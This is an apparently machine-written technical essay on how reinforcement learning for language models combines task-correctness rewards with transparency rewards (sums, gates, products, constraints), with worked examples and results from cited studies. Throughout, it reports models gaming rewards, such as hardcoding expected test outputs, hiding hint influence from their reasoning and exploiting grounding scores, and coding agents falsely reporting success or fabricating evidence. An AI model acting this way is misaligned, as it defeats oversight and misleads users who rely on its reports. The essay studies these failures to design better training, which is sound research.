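# Combining task rewards with transparency rewards: sums, gates, constraints and priority orders

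## Two rewards and five ways to combine them

Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes a response, the program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This score is the task reward. People may also want to follow the model's reasoning, or to know that its account of its own work is true, and researchers have started to reward those things too. A transparency reward is any score for letting others see how, or how well, the model did the task. Developers who use both rewards have to decide how to combine them, including how much correctness they will give up for more transparency and whether an openly reported failure should earn any reward.

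### How the training works

Many experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt $q$ the current model writes a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then compares the responses with one another. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

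$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning models, each group has 16 responses. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing on that prompt. (The normalisation can also blur real differences between responses when $r_i$ is itself a combination of several rewards.)

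Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $o_i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The objective increases with $\rho_i$ when the advantage is positive and decreases with it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the incentive to move $\rho_i$ far from 1 in a single step, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model.

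When the reward comes only at the end of a response, the method in *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word). Training therefore makes the reasoning and the answer more or less likely together. This matters for transparency because a muddled paragraph in a correct response becomes more likely along with the answer, even if it did not contribute to that answer.

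### What a correctness reward leaves open

The checker for a mathematics problem examines only the final answer, so two responses with the same answer get the same reward, even if one contains a real derivation and the other is a guess with a derivation made up to fit it.

DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, and put no other constraints on the reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before each answer, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language and accepted a slight loss of performance. It had avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because large-scale training against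 one tends to end in reward hacking, where the model earns a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, produced a failure that is harder to spot than unreadable reasoning. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which the prompt included a professor's guess, correct three times in four, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what the model would get by copying the guess. When the guess was wrong, the model increasingly gave the wrong answer too, but its chain of thought seldom mentioned the guess. In another task, the model repaired faulty programs and was rewarded for passing the visible tests. Its pass rate approached 100% on those tests but stalled at around 32% on hidden ones, because it had learned to hardcode a table of the expected outputs,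 which its reasoning almost never mentioned.

A correctness reward can make reasoning more or less transparent, and the reward itself gives the developer no control over which. The title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) refers to cases where training on checkable answers makes reasoning easier to monitor without anyone asking for it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that this improvement depends strongly on the mix of training data.

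### Four properties and how to measure them

In experiments on combining rewards, "transparency" refers to at least four properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Legibility is how easily a reader, or a weaker model, can follow and check the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a judge model rate it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused trace that explores dead ends can still get a 4 if it is easy to follow. A companion score, coverage, rates whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer. They grade only correct responses to hard problems, so the scores don't cover incorrect ones. The five reasoning models they tested all averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility, which leaves little room for improvement,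 but training can lower the scores. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the same scale and take the geometric mean of legibility and coverage. After 200 training steps that rewarded shorter reasoning, the mean for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Faithfulness is how far the stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to check this directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The faithfulness score, which is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the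 hint, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The score depends on how it is measured, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the answer texts did, so a developer who rewards acknowledgement has to decide which text to score.

The truncation test approaches faithfulness from another side. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer from what was left, and recorded how often it gave the same answer as with the full text. Call that match rate $m(x)$, where $x$ is the fraction of the reasoning kept. The area over the curve is

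$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\, dx$$

This measure is near 0 if the model would have given its final answer before any reasoning, and it grows with the amount of reasoning that the answer depends on. Across eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found values from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the science questions and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

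A low value is only a warning sign, since reasoning that comes after the decision may still describe it accurately. Measures in this family also don't agree with one another. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares an early-answering measure with a measure of whether the model's internal commitment to an answer and its written conclusion arrive at the same time. The correlation over 56 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.05, so rewarding "faithfulness" means rewarding one of these measures in particular.

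Monitorability is how reliably an observer can infer a given property of the behaviour from the reasoning text. It requires less than faithfulness, because a trace can contain the evidence an observer needs without being a full explanation. The observer, or monitor, is usually a second model. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), it reads the chain of thought without the final answer and tries to infer, for example, whether a hint influenced the response or which theorems the model applied. A common score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with shares of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes such tests and uses the same frontier model as the monitor throughout.

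When the test uses hints, a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Fu and colleagues derive how much uncertainty this adds to a monitor's detection rate. If a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it, the hint caused at least three quarters of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers could then be catching anywhere from 47% to 80% of the ones the hint caused, depending on which ones it flagged. The standard metric gives the upper figure.

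Honest self-report is the simplest of the four to state. It means that the model's account of its work matches the facts. This is practical to check for coding agents because they leave a log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log, and counts runs in which the agent claims that tests passed without having run any, or doesn't mention a destructive command. *AgentSWE* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a report counts as false only if the records contradict it. A later failure on a held-out test is not enough. In one case that met this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both development examples, although the final file differed from every version it had run.

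A report can be honest about a failed task, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds. Misreporting is probably more worrying when the task fails, because the user may be relying on something that does not work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents on long programming projects, two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports fabricated success, meaning claims of completion with fake evidence, in 26% of failed runs.

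*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these measures to the same trained models. It found modest trade-offs between accuracy and transparency when models were trained on a reward for only one of them. Training two models on correctness alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average and lowered acknowledgement of hints by 1.8. On one of the two, Qwen3-14B, a version of the area over the curve fell on all four benchmarks and legibility fell by about 2 points out of 100. The paper also tested rewarding only reasoning that other models could continue from partway through and reach the same answer. On Qwen3-14B, this raised acknowledgement of hints by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy by 3.2.

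### The five forms

We write $r$ for the task reward of a response and $h$ for its transparency reward. A policy $\pi$ is a model viewed as a rule for producing responses, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the responses the policy produces.

| Form | Formula | What it lets a model trade |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda h]$ | Correctness for transparency, or the reverse, at a fixed rate: one unit of $h$ is worth $\lambda$ units of $r$ |
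| Gate | Maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda h \cdot \mathbb{1}(r \ge t)]$ | Transparency on failed responses, which it can give up at no cost |
| Constraint | Maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \ge c$ | Any transparency above the minimum $c$, and none below it |
| Lexicographic order | Maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$ among the policies with the highest $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, or the same with $r$ and $h$ swapped | Any amount of the lower objective for the smallest gain on the higher one, and never the reverse |
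| Separate rewards | Update along $A^{r}\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{answer}) + A^{h}\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{report})$ | Nothing within a single score, though both updates change the same model |

The formulas for the weighted sum and the gate follow *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The symbol $\mathbb{1}(r \ge t)$ equals 1 when the task reward reaches the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the task is pass or fail, the gated reward is $1 + \lambda h$ for a pass and 0 for a failure. One can also reverse the gate and give the task reward only to responses that are transparent enough.

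A constraint is formulated quite differently from a weighted sum, but the two are more alike in the training code. Anwar and colleagues maximise how much information the chain of thought carries about the output, while limiting how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought may drift from those of the original model. They turn the limit into a penalty, which in effect gives a weighted sum whose penalty weight rises when the drift exceeds the limit and falls when the drift is below it.

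The same experiment also uses the form in the last row of the table, since the information reward updates only the reasoning tokens and the drift penalty only the output tokens. Other researchers separate the rewards by having the model write a "confession" after its answer, which earns a separate reward. Real training set-ups freely mix the forms in the table.

It also simplifies by treating $h$ as a score for the text alone. Fu and colleagues reward a response according to two judgments: whether the final answer does what a planted influence pushed for, and whether the reasoning openly attributes the decision to that influence. The response receives +4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Disclosing the influence is therefore rewarded only if the model followed it, and a model that resists the influence scores lower than one that follows it and says so.

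### Four policies

To compare the forms, we can apply each one to the same four hypothetical policies, any of which training could produce. The figures are invented, and each share is out of all the policy's responses, whether right or wrong.

| Policy | Share correct | Share transparent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 100% |
| D | 55% | 95% |

The five forms will choose differently among them.

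## Adding the rewards with weights

The most direct way to combine the two rewards is to add them. The developer picks a weight $\lambda$, gives each response the score $r + \lambda h$, and trains on that score with no other change to the training code. Weighted sums are also common outside transparency. *SURF* (2026), a paper on how to choose the weights, describes them as practical for balancing criteria such as helpfulness, faithfulness and harmlessness.

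### What a sum has going for it

Under a sum, the model can learn even from failed responses. Suppose that all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong but 4 are transparent. The model would learn nothing from these responses with a correctness reward alone. With a sum, the 4 transparent responses earn $\lambda$ and the other 12 earn 0, which gives the same advantages as 4 correct responses out of 16 would under a correctness reward. The model still can't solve the problem, but it learns to make its failed responses easier for people to follow.

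The weight also expresses the whole trade-off as one number that people can state and argue about. The weighted sums for the four hypothetical policies are as follows.

| Weight $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.65 | A |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.50 | B |
| 4 | 2.10 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.35 | B and C |
| 6 | 2.70 | 6.20 | 6.40 | 6.25 | C |

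B scores 10 points lower than A on correctness and 60 points higher on transparency, so its weighted sum is higher than A's if $\lambda$ exceeds 10/60, or 1/6. C scores 40 points lower than B on correctness and only 10 points higher on transparency, so its weighted sum is higher than B's only if $\lambda$ exceeds 4. Any weight between 1/6 and 4 therefore selects B. A developer who thinks the right weight is about 0.8 could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still get the same policy.

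With GRPO, the size of the weight makes no difference in some groups. In the group of 16 failures, the rewards and their standard deviation are both proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels, and a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 10. The same is true when every response is correct. The weight affects the trade-off between correctness and transparency only in groups where both vary. If most prompts are far too hard or far too easy for the model, even a tiny weight can push the model strongly towards transparency.

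### The policy that no weight selects

Policy D is 55% correct and 95% transparent. None of the other three policies matches or beats it on both measures, so it lies on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. But D has a higher weighted sum than B only if $\lambda$ is above 5, and a higher one than C only if $\lambda$ is below 3, so no weight makes D score higher than both.

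The reason is geometric. If the policies are plotted with correctness on one axis and transparency on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available policy. The line can only stop at the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. D lies just inside the band, between B and C, so the line never stops there. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same geometry for any number of objectives. *ParetoHqD* (2025) covers the extreme case of a front that curves inwards all the way, where only the two endpoints can maximise the sum.

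A reasonable reply to this objection is that a single model could in principle mix policies, because language models sample their responses. A model that behaves like B on half of its responses and like C on the other half is 60% correct and 95% transparent, which is better than D. If every mixture is available, the front has no dents, and a sum misses only policies that some mixture beats.

In practice, training may not find the mixture. Lu and colleagues argue that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, so we should expect dents. Even if training could find the mixture, the developer couldn't select it by choosing a weight. The 60/95 mixture is optimal only at $\lambda = 4$, where B, C and every other mixture of the two are also optimal. (The penalty for drifting from the reference model can break the tie, but the developer doesn't choose where.) Someone who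 wants 95% transparency would do better to require it directly.

### Trading one for the other

A sum always lets a model make up for less transparency with more correctness. A gain of $10\lambda$ points in correctness offsets a 10-point fall in transparency, whether transparency started at 95% or at 15%. When both scores are pass or fail, a single response gets $1+\lambda$ if it is correct and transparent, $1$ if it is only correct, $\lambda$ if it is only transparent, and $0$ if it is neither. A correct but opaque response therefore scores higher than a transparent but incorrect one if $\lambda$ is below 1, and lower if $\lambda$ is above 1.

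Giving up some transparency for better answers seems fine if transparency is a convenience, as when a developer would like tidier reasoning. It is harder to accept if transparency is meant to let somebody catch a dangerous mistake, because extra correct answers elsewhere don't help anyone catch that mistake.

The sum also depends only on the two averages, not on which responses are transparent. Under policy B, 20% of responses are wrong and 10% are opaque, so the weighted sum is $0.8 + 0.9\lambda$. It is the same whether the opaque responses are all correct or all wrong, though in the second case half of B's failures are hidden.

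### Sums in practice

DeepSeek added R1's language reward, the proportion of words in the target language, directly to the final reward, in effect giving it a weight of 1. Leaving other rewards aside, a correct response with a fifth of its reasoning in the wrong language earns 1.8, and a wrong response with all its reasoning in the target language earns 1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted because people prefer the more readable text. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined during training without the reward and held steady with it. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, but coding performance fell slightly.

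Later results differ on whether a language-consistency reward has to lower task performance. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found that such a reward reduced the drift away from the target language but left a persistent trade-off between performance and staying in that language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. However, those models also received a second reward, for aligning their reasoning across languages, which may explain the gain in accuracy.

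Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning, and varied the weights. They weighted clarity half as much as accuracy in one setting and one and a half times as much in another. Tripling the relative weight had little effect. With GRPO, accuracy went from 83.2% to 83.7% and clarity from 96.2% to 97.0%. Equal weights gave 83.2% accuracy and 93.5% clarity, so clarity did not rise consistently with its weight. However, clarity was already close to its maximum and was scored by a simple rule, so there was little room for a trade-off.

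Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tried a wider range of weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up medical evidence, write a summary in which each claim cites a retrieved passage, and then answer the question. A separate model estimates how well the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the transparency reward is the average of the scores; otherwise it is −0.5. The evidence score in the table was not used in training. It measures, on a 100-point scale, how well the model's claims match those that physicians wrote for the same questions.

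| Weight on the transparency reward | Accuracy (%) | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.56 | 58.7 |
| 0.1 | 74.70 | 65.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.85 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 75.12 | 82.6 |
| 0.8 | 74.68 | 85.5 |
| 1.0 | 74.05 | 86.2 |

Raising the weight to 0.5 increased the evidence score by 24 points with no clear loss of accuracy, as the differences in accuracy over that range were about as large as the variation between random seeds. Going from 0.5 to 1 added only 3.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to hedging. Hedging makes sense as a response to the reward, since a cautious claim is easier to support than a definite one.

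This is not a clean test of a sum, because at every weight above 0 there was also a gate that withheld the accuracy reward for a correct answer unless the citations passed the check. There was no gate at weight 0, so the early gains may be due as much to the gate as to the weight.

A separate run isolates the sum by keeping the weight of 0.5 and removing the gate. Accuracy was 74.95% and the evidence score was 74.2. The share of claims with no citation that supported them was 12.8%, compared with 28.5% with neither the gate nor the transparency reward, and 4.7% with both. The sum alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction. It probably didn't achieve the rest because, ignoring the smaller rewards for good searching, a correct answer with a fabricated citation still earned $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, while a wrong answer with perfect citations could earn at most 0.5.

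### Making a sum behave like "and"

The problem of substitution came up before transparency rewards, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. Developers who wanted a model to be both helpful and harmless often trained a reward model for each property and took a weighted sum of the two scores.

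These scores have no upper limit. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a difference in score is a log-odds. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem this causes. One response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two properties. Another has a 45% chance on the first property and a 99% chance on the second. In log-odds, the first response scores 2.2 + 2.2 and the second −0.2 + 4.6. The two responses tie at 4.4, even though the second is probably worse than the reference on the first property.

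Their remedy is to transform each score before adding:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each term is now the log-probability that the response is "good" on property $i$, meaning better than the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if the judgments on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, $u$ is the log-probability that the response is good on every property. The first response now has a probability of 0.81 and the second 0.45, and training favours the first by a factor of about 1.8.

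Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat that model's median on both properties. Part of the benefit came from the logarithm flattening out at high scores, which leaves the model less to gain from exploiting the reward model's errors. But the advantage also appeared when the model had barely drifted and had little chance to exploit those errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the "and" effect.

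The nearest equivalent for the four hypothetical policies is to multiply the two shares, which gives 0.27 for A, 0.72 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.52 for D, so B scores highest. Applying the method to individual responses is harder when a program checks the answers. A failed response has zero probability of being correct, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no amount of transparency can offset that. A developer would have to set a minimum value for the logarithm, and that minimum would determine how much a transparent failure is worth compared with an opaque success.

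### Sums with an honesty term

More recent experiments have included honesty or truthfulness in the sum, with mixed results. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. In one comparison, they normalised the three scores, added them with equal weights and trained the model on the total with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.676, but honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146, even though those two scores together had two thirds of the weight.

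Shen and colleagues take this as evidence against training on a single combined reward. I­t is not obvious that the sum is to blame, though. They also tested MODPO, which gives the three objectives fixed weights too but learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. It raised all three scores, to 0.618, 0.348 and 0.233. Adding up the changes, MODPO gained 0.125 and PPO only 0.041. So, allowing for the normalisation, PPO did worse on the very total it was training on, which suggests a failure of optimisation more than a flaw in the formula. (Learned reward models supplied all of these scores, so none of them is a direct check on whether the answers were true.)

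Helpfulness and honesty did not always conflict. They had a correlation of 0.715 across the evaluation set and disagreed in 24.2% of samples. Even in a test built from 7,500 pairs where the two disagreed, MODPO scored higher than the original model on both. Other pairs of rewards conflict because of how they are defined. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a sum of coverage, which rewards adding content, and faithfulness, which here penalises content that is absent from a reference text.

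In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) used two sums. With the first, they trained a model to judge search answers sentence by sentence, rewarding correctness plus 0.5 times faithfulness to the supporting documents. Compared with supervised training alone, this sum improved the judge's ability to pick out the worst answer but not its ability to spot incorrect sentences. With an added bonus for catching incorrect sentences, which made up 13% of the data, both abilities improved. They then used the finished judge in a second sum, of correctness and general preference, to train a model that writes answers. On 94 difficult queries, this sum raised the number of fully correct answers from 48 to 59, compared with 50 for the correctness reward alone and 53 for the preference reward alone. The combined reward also did best on usefulness, so there was no trade-off in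 this case.

In *TruthRL* (2025), the honesty term covers admitting ignorance. The target is a truthfulness score

$$T = w_1 a + w_2 d - w_3 f$$

in which $a$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, $d$ the share that it declines to answer because it is uncertain, and $f$ the share that it answers with a hallucination. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats declining only when $p\,w_1 - (1-p)\,w_3 > w_2$, or

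$$p > \frac{w_2 + w_3}{w_1 + w_3}$$

Here the exchange rate sets how likely the model must be to be right before answering earns more reward than declining. Calibration rewards, which score a model's stated confidence, build on a similar idea. In one of the paper's main results, training cut hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4%. Substitution is still possible. With $w_1 = w_3 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, a model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time scores 0.2, as does a model that answers a fifth of the questions, all correctly, and declines the rest.

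## Rewarding transparency only when the answer is correct

A weighted sum rewards transparency whether or not the answer is correct. This helps while a model is still failing, but presentation is often easier to learn than correctness, and a model can get the transparency reward without improving at the task. A success gate gives the transparency reward only when the answer is correct.

The gate also makes a large weight safer. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever the weight, so a weight above 1 no longer makes a transparent failure earn more than an opaque success. This matters most when the transparency score is easy to fool, for instance when another language model supplies it. Mistakes in the score can change how correct responses rank against each other, but they can't rank a wrong response above a correct one.

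### Hard gates, products and smooth gates

The formula $r + \lambda h \cdot \mathbb{1}(r \ge t)$ uses a hard gate. A developer can also multiply the two rewards. If both are pass or fail, a single response earns the following rewards:

| Response | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and transparent | $1+\lambda$ | $1+\lambda$ | 1 |
| Correct but opaque | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but transparent | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 |
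| Wrong and opaque | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product is stricter than the hard gate because it gives a correct but opaque answer no reward. It suits a developer who has no use for answers that nobody can check.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a hard gate to train search agents. Its transparency reward $R_r$ comes from a rubric that takes citations into account. The total reward is $(1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o R_r$, where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on the rubric. Apart from the scale, this is a hard gate with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 0.43 when $\alpha$ is 0.3.

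A smooth gate is for tasks with partial credit. The reward is $r + \lambda\, g(r)\, h$, where the multiplier $g(r)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves.

### The four policies under a gate

To score the four hypothetical policies with a hard gate, we need to know how often a response is both correct and transparent. Suppose correctness and transparency are independent within each policy, so that its right and wrong answers are equally likely to be transparent. If a share $p$ of a policy's responses are correct and a share $q$ are transparent, the policy scores $p + \lambda pq = p(1+\lambda q)$.

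Policy A scores $0.9 + 0.27\lambda$ and B scores $0.8 + 0.72\lambda$, so B beats A when $\lambda$ is above $0.1/0.45 = 2/9$. This is a little higher than the sum's threshold of 1/6 because B's transparency on its failures no longer counts.

C never beats B. All of C's correct answers are transparent, but it has only half as many correct answers as B. At a weight of 6, where the sum selected C, the gated scores are 5.12 for B and 2.80 for C. D never beats B either. A developer who sets the weight far too high therefore still gets B, which is a real advantage over the sum. (Someone who needs 95% transparency can't get it this way, though.)

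The gated score depends on which responses are opaque, a problem that the assumption of independence obscures. One in ten of B's responses is opaque. If all the opaque responses are correct, B scores $0.8 + 0.7\lambda$. If they are all wrong, it scores $0.8 + 0.8\lambda$. The gate therefore gives a higher score to the version of B that hides half of its failures, while the sum gives both versions the same score.

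Rewarding transparency only when the answer is correct may be less of a problem for a chain of thought than it seems. A model writes its reasoning before it knows whether its answer will pass, so it can't easily be clear only when it is right, and habits learned on successes may carry over to failures. This argument is weaker for a coding agent's final message, which is written after the agent sees the test results. If the transparency reward scores stated confidence, giving it only on success also encourages overconfidence.

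### The search-agent case

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a developer replacing a sum with a gate. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The training used LoRA, which updates only a small add-on to the model.

With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy levelled off below that of a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Verma then switched to F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Training became more stable, but the model still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and didn't use what it found. So Verma added four terms for behaviour:

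$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

The grounding term compares the words of the answer with the retrieved passages. It is the transparency reward in this sum because a reader can trace a grounded answer to its source. The other three terms penalize making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed tool calls.

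At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged over the datasets. By step 1000, this had fallen to about 19.9%, although grounding had reached about 88% and the training score was 0.50, which looked healthy. Around step 1302, responses became very long and training collapsed. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1416.

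The formula explains this outcome, because an agent that searches once and answers in words taken from the passage collects the grounding reward and avoids most of the penalties, whether or not the answer is right. The figures for step 1000 show about one query per question, which the cost penalty encourages, although Verma describes the agent as searching a lot.

Verma concluded that new weights would only move the problem, and put the four extra terms behind a smooth gate:

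$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot(\text{the four other terms})$$

The multiplier, which again uses the logistic function $\sigma$, is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Because $\sigma(\text{F1})$ only varies between 0.5 and 0.73, the gate mainly multiplies the extra terms by F1 and shrinks them somewhat. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

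Four more runs each changed one thing about the final design. One removed Clip-Cov, a method for keeping the model's outputs from becoming too uniform or too random.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 only, with no extra terms | Collapsed after excessive searching; Verma stopped it at about step 600 |
| Weighted sum, with no gate | Survived but did worse and declined |
| No Clip-Cov | Survived, but performance swung up and down and multi-step questions suffered |
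| Fixed-weight gate | Did worst of the four |

The ungated run didn't collapse this time, so the gate can't be what prevents collapse, and Verma claims only that it improves the quality of learning. The extra terms seem to matter more for preventing collapse, because when all the responses to a question have the same F1, the model can still learn from differences in grounding or cost.

The fixed-weight result is harder to interpret. Verma describes the change as a constant gate instead of an adaptive one. If the constant also applies to wrong answers, the reward is another weighted sum with smaller weights, and it is unclear why this run should do worse than the ungated one. Verma also tried to remove the extra terms one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory, the run without the cost penalty was paused early, and the run without the redundancy penalty hadn't started.

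These results come from one small model. Two tests of its final version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy that led to the gate. The same version of the agent scored highest in both tests, so the order of the designs may well be right, but the size of any improvement is very uncertain.

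The failure of the sum is more credible because *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar one. It trained a search agent on exact match plus rewards for faithful reasoning. When the faithfulness reward was present from the start, the model learned to exploit it and ended up less accurate. Weights above 0.05 also hurt performance. The remedy was to use weights of 0.05 and 0.02 and introduce the faithfulness reward later, so a gate is not the only solution.

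### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma argues that a hard gate "fights the optimizer" because it jumps from 0 to 1, whereas a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. This would matter if training differentiated the reward, but policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never do. They rely on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

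in which the reward $R(o)$ is just a number that multiplies the gradient of the model's log-probability. In GRPO it enters only through the advantage. A jump in the reward therefore causes no mathematical difficulty. What a smooth gate can do is distinguish a half-right answer from a completely wrong one. If the task is pass or fail, F1 is replaced by 0 or 1 and Verma's gate becomes a hard gate with the weights multiplied by 0.73.

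None of Verma's four runs compares a smooth gate with a hard one, and a table in a later chapter even describes the successful gate as hard. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did make the comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a second model that scored its reasoning for factual accuracy, rigour and coherence. This is a score for the quality of the reasoning more than for its transparency, but it raises the same problem of combination. They tried three rewards:

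- a hard gate, which counts the reasoning score only if the program passes every test
- a soft gate, which multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed
- a plain sum

Over the first 500 training steps, the hard gate did best on a coding benchmark and the sum did worst. Under the sum, the reasoning score nearly reached its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate.

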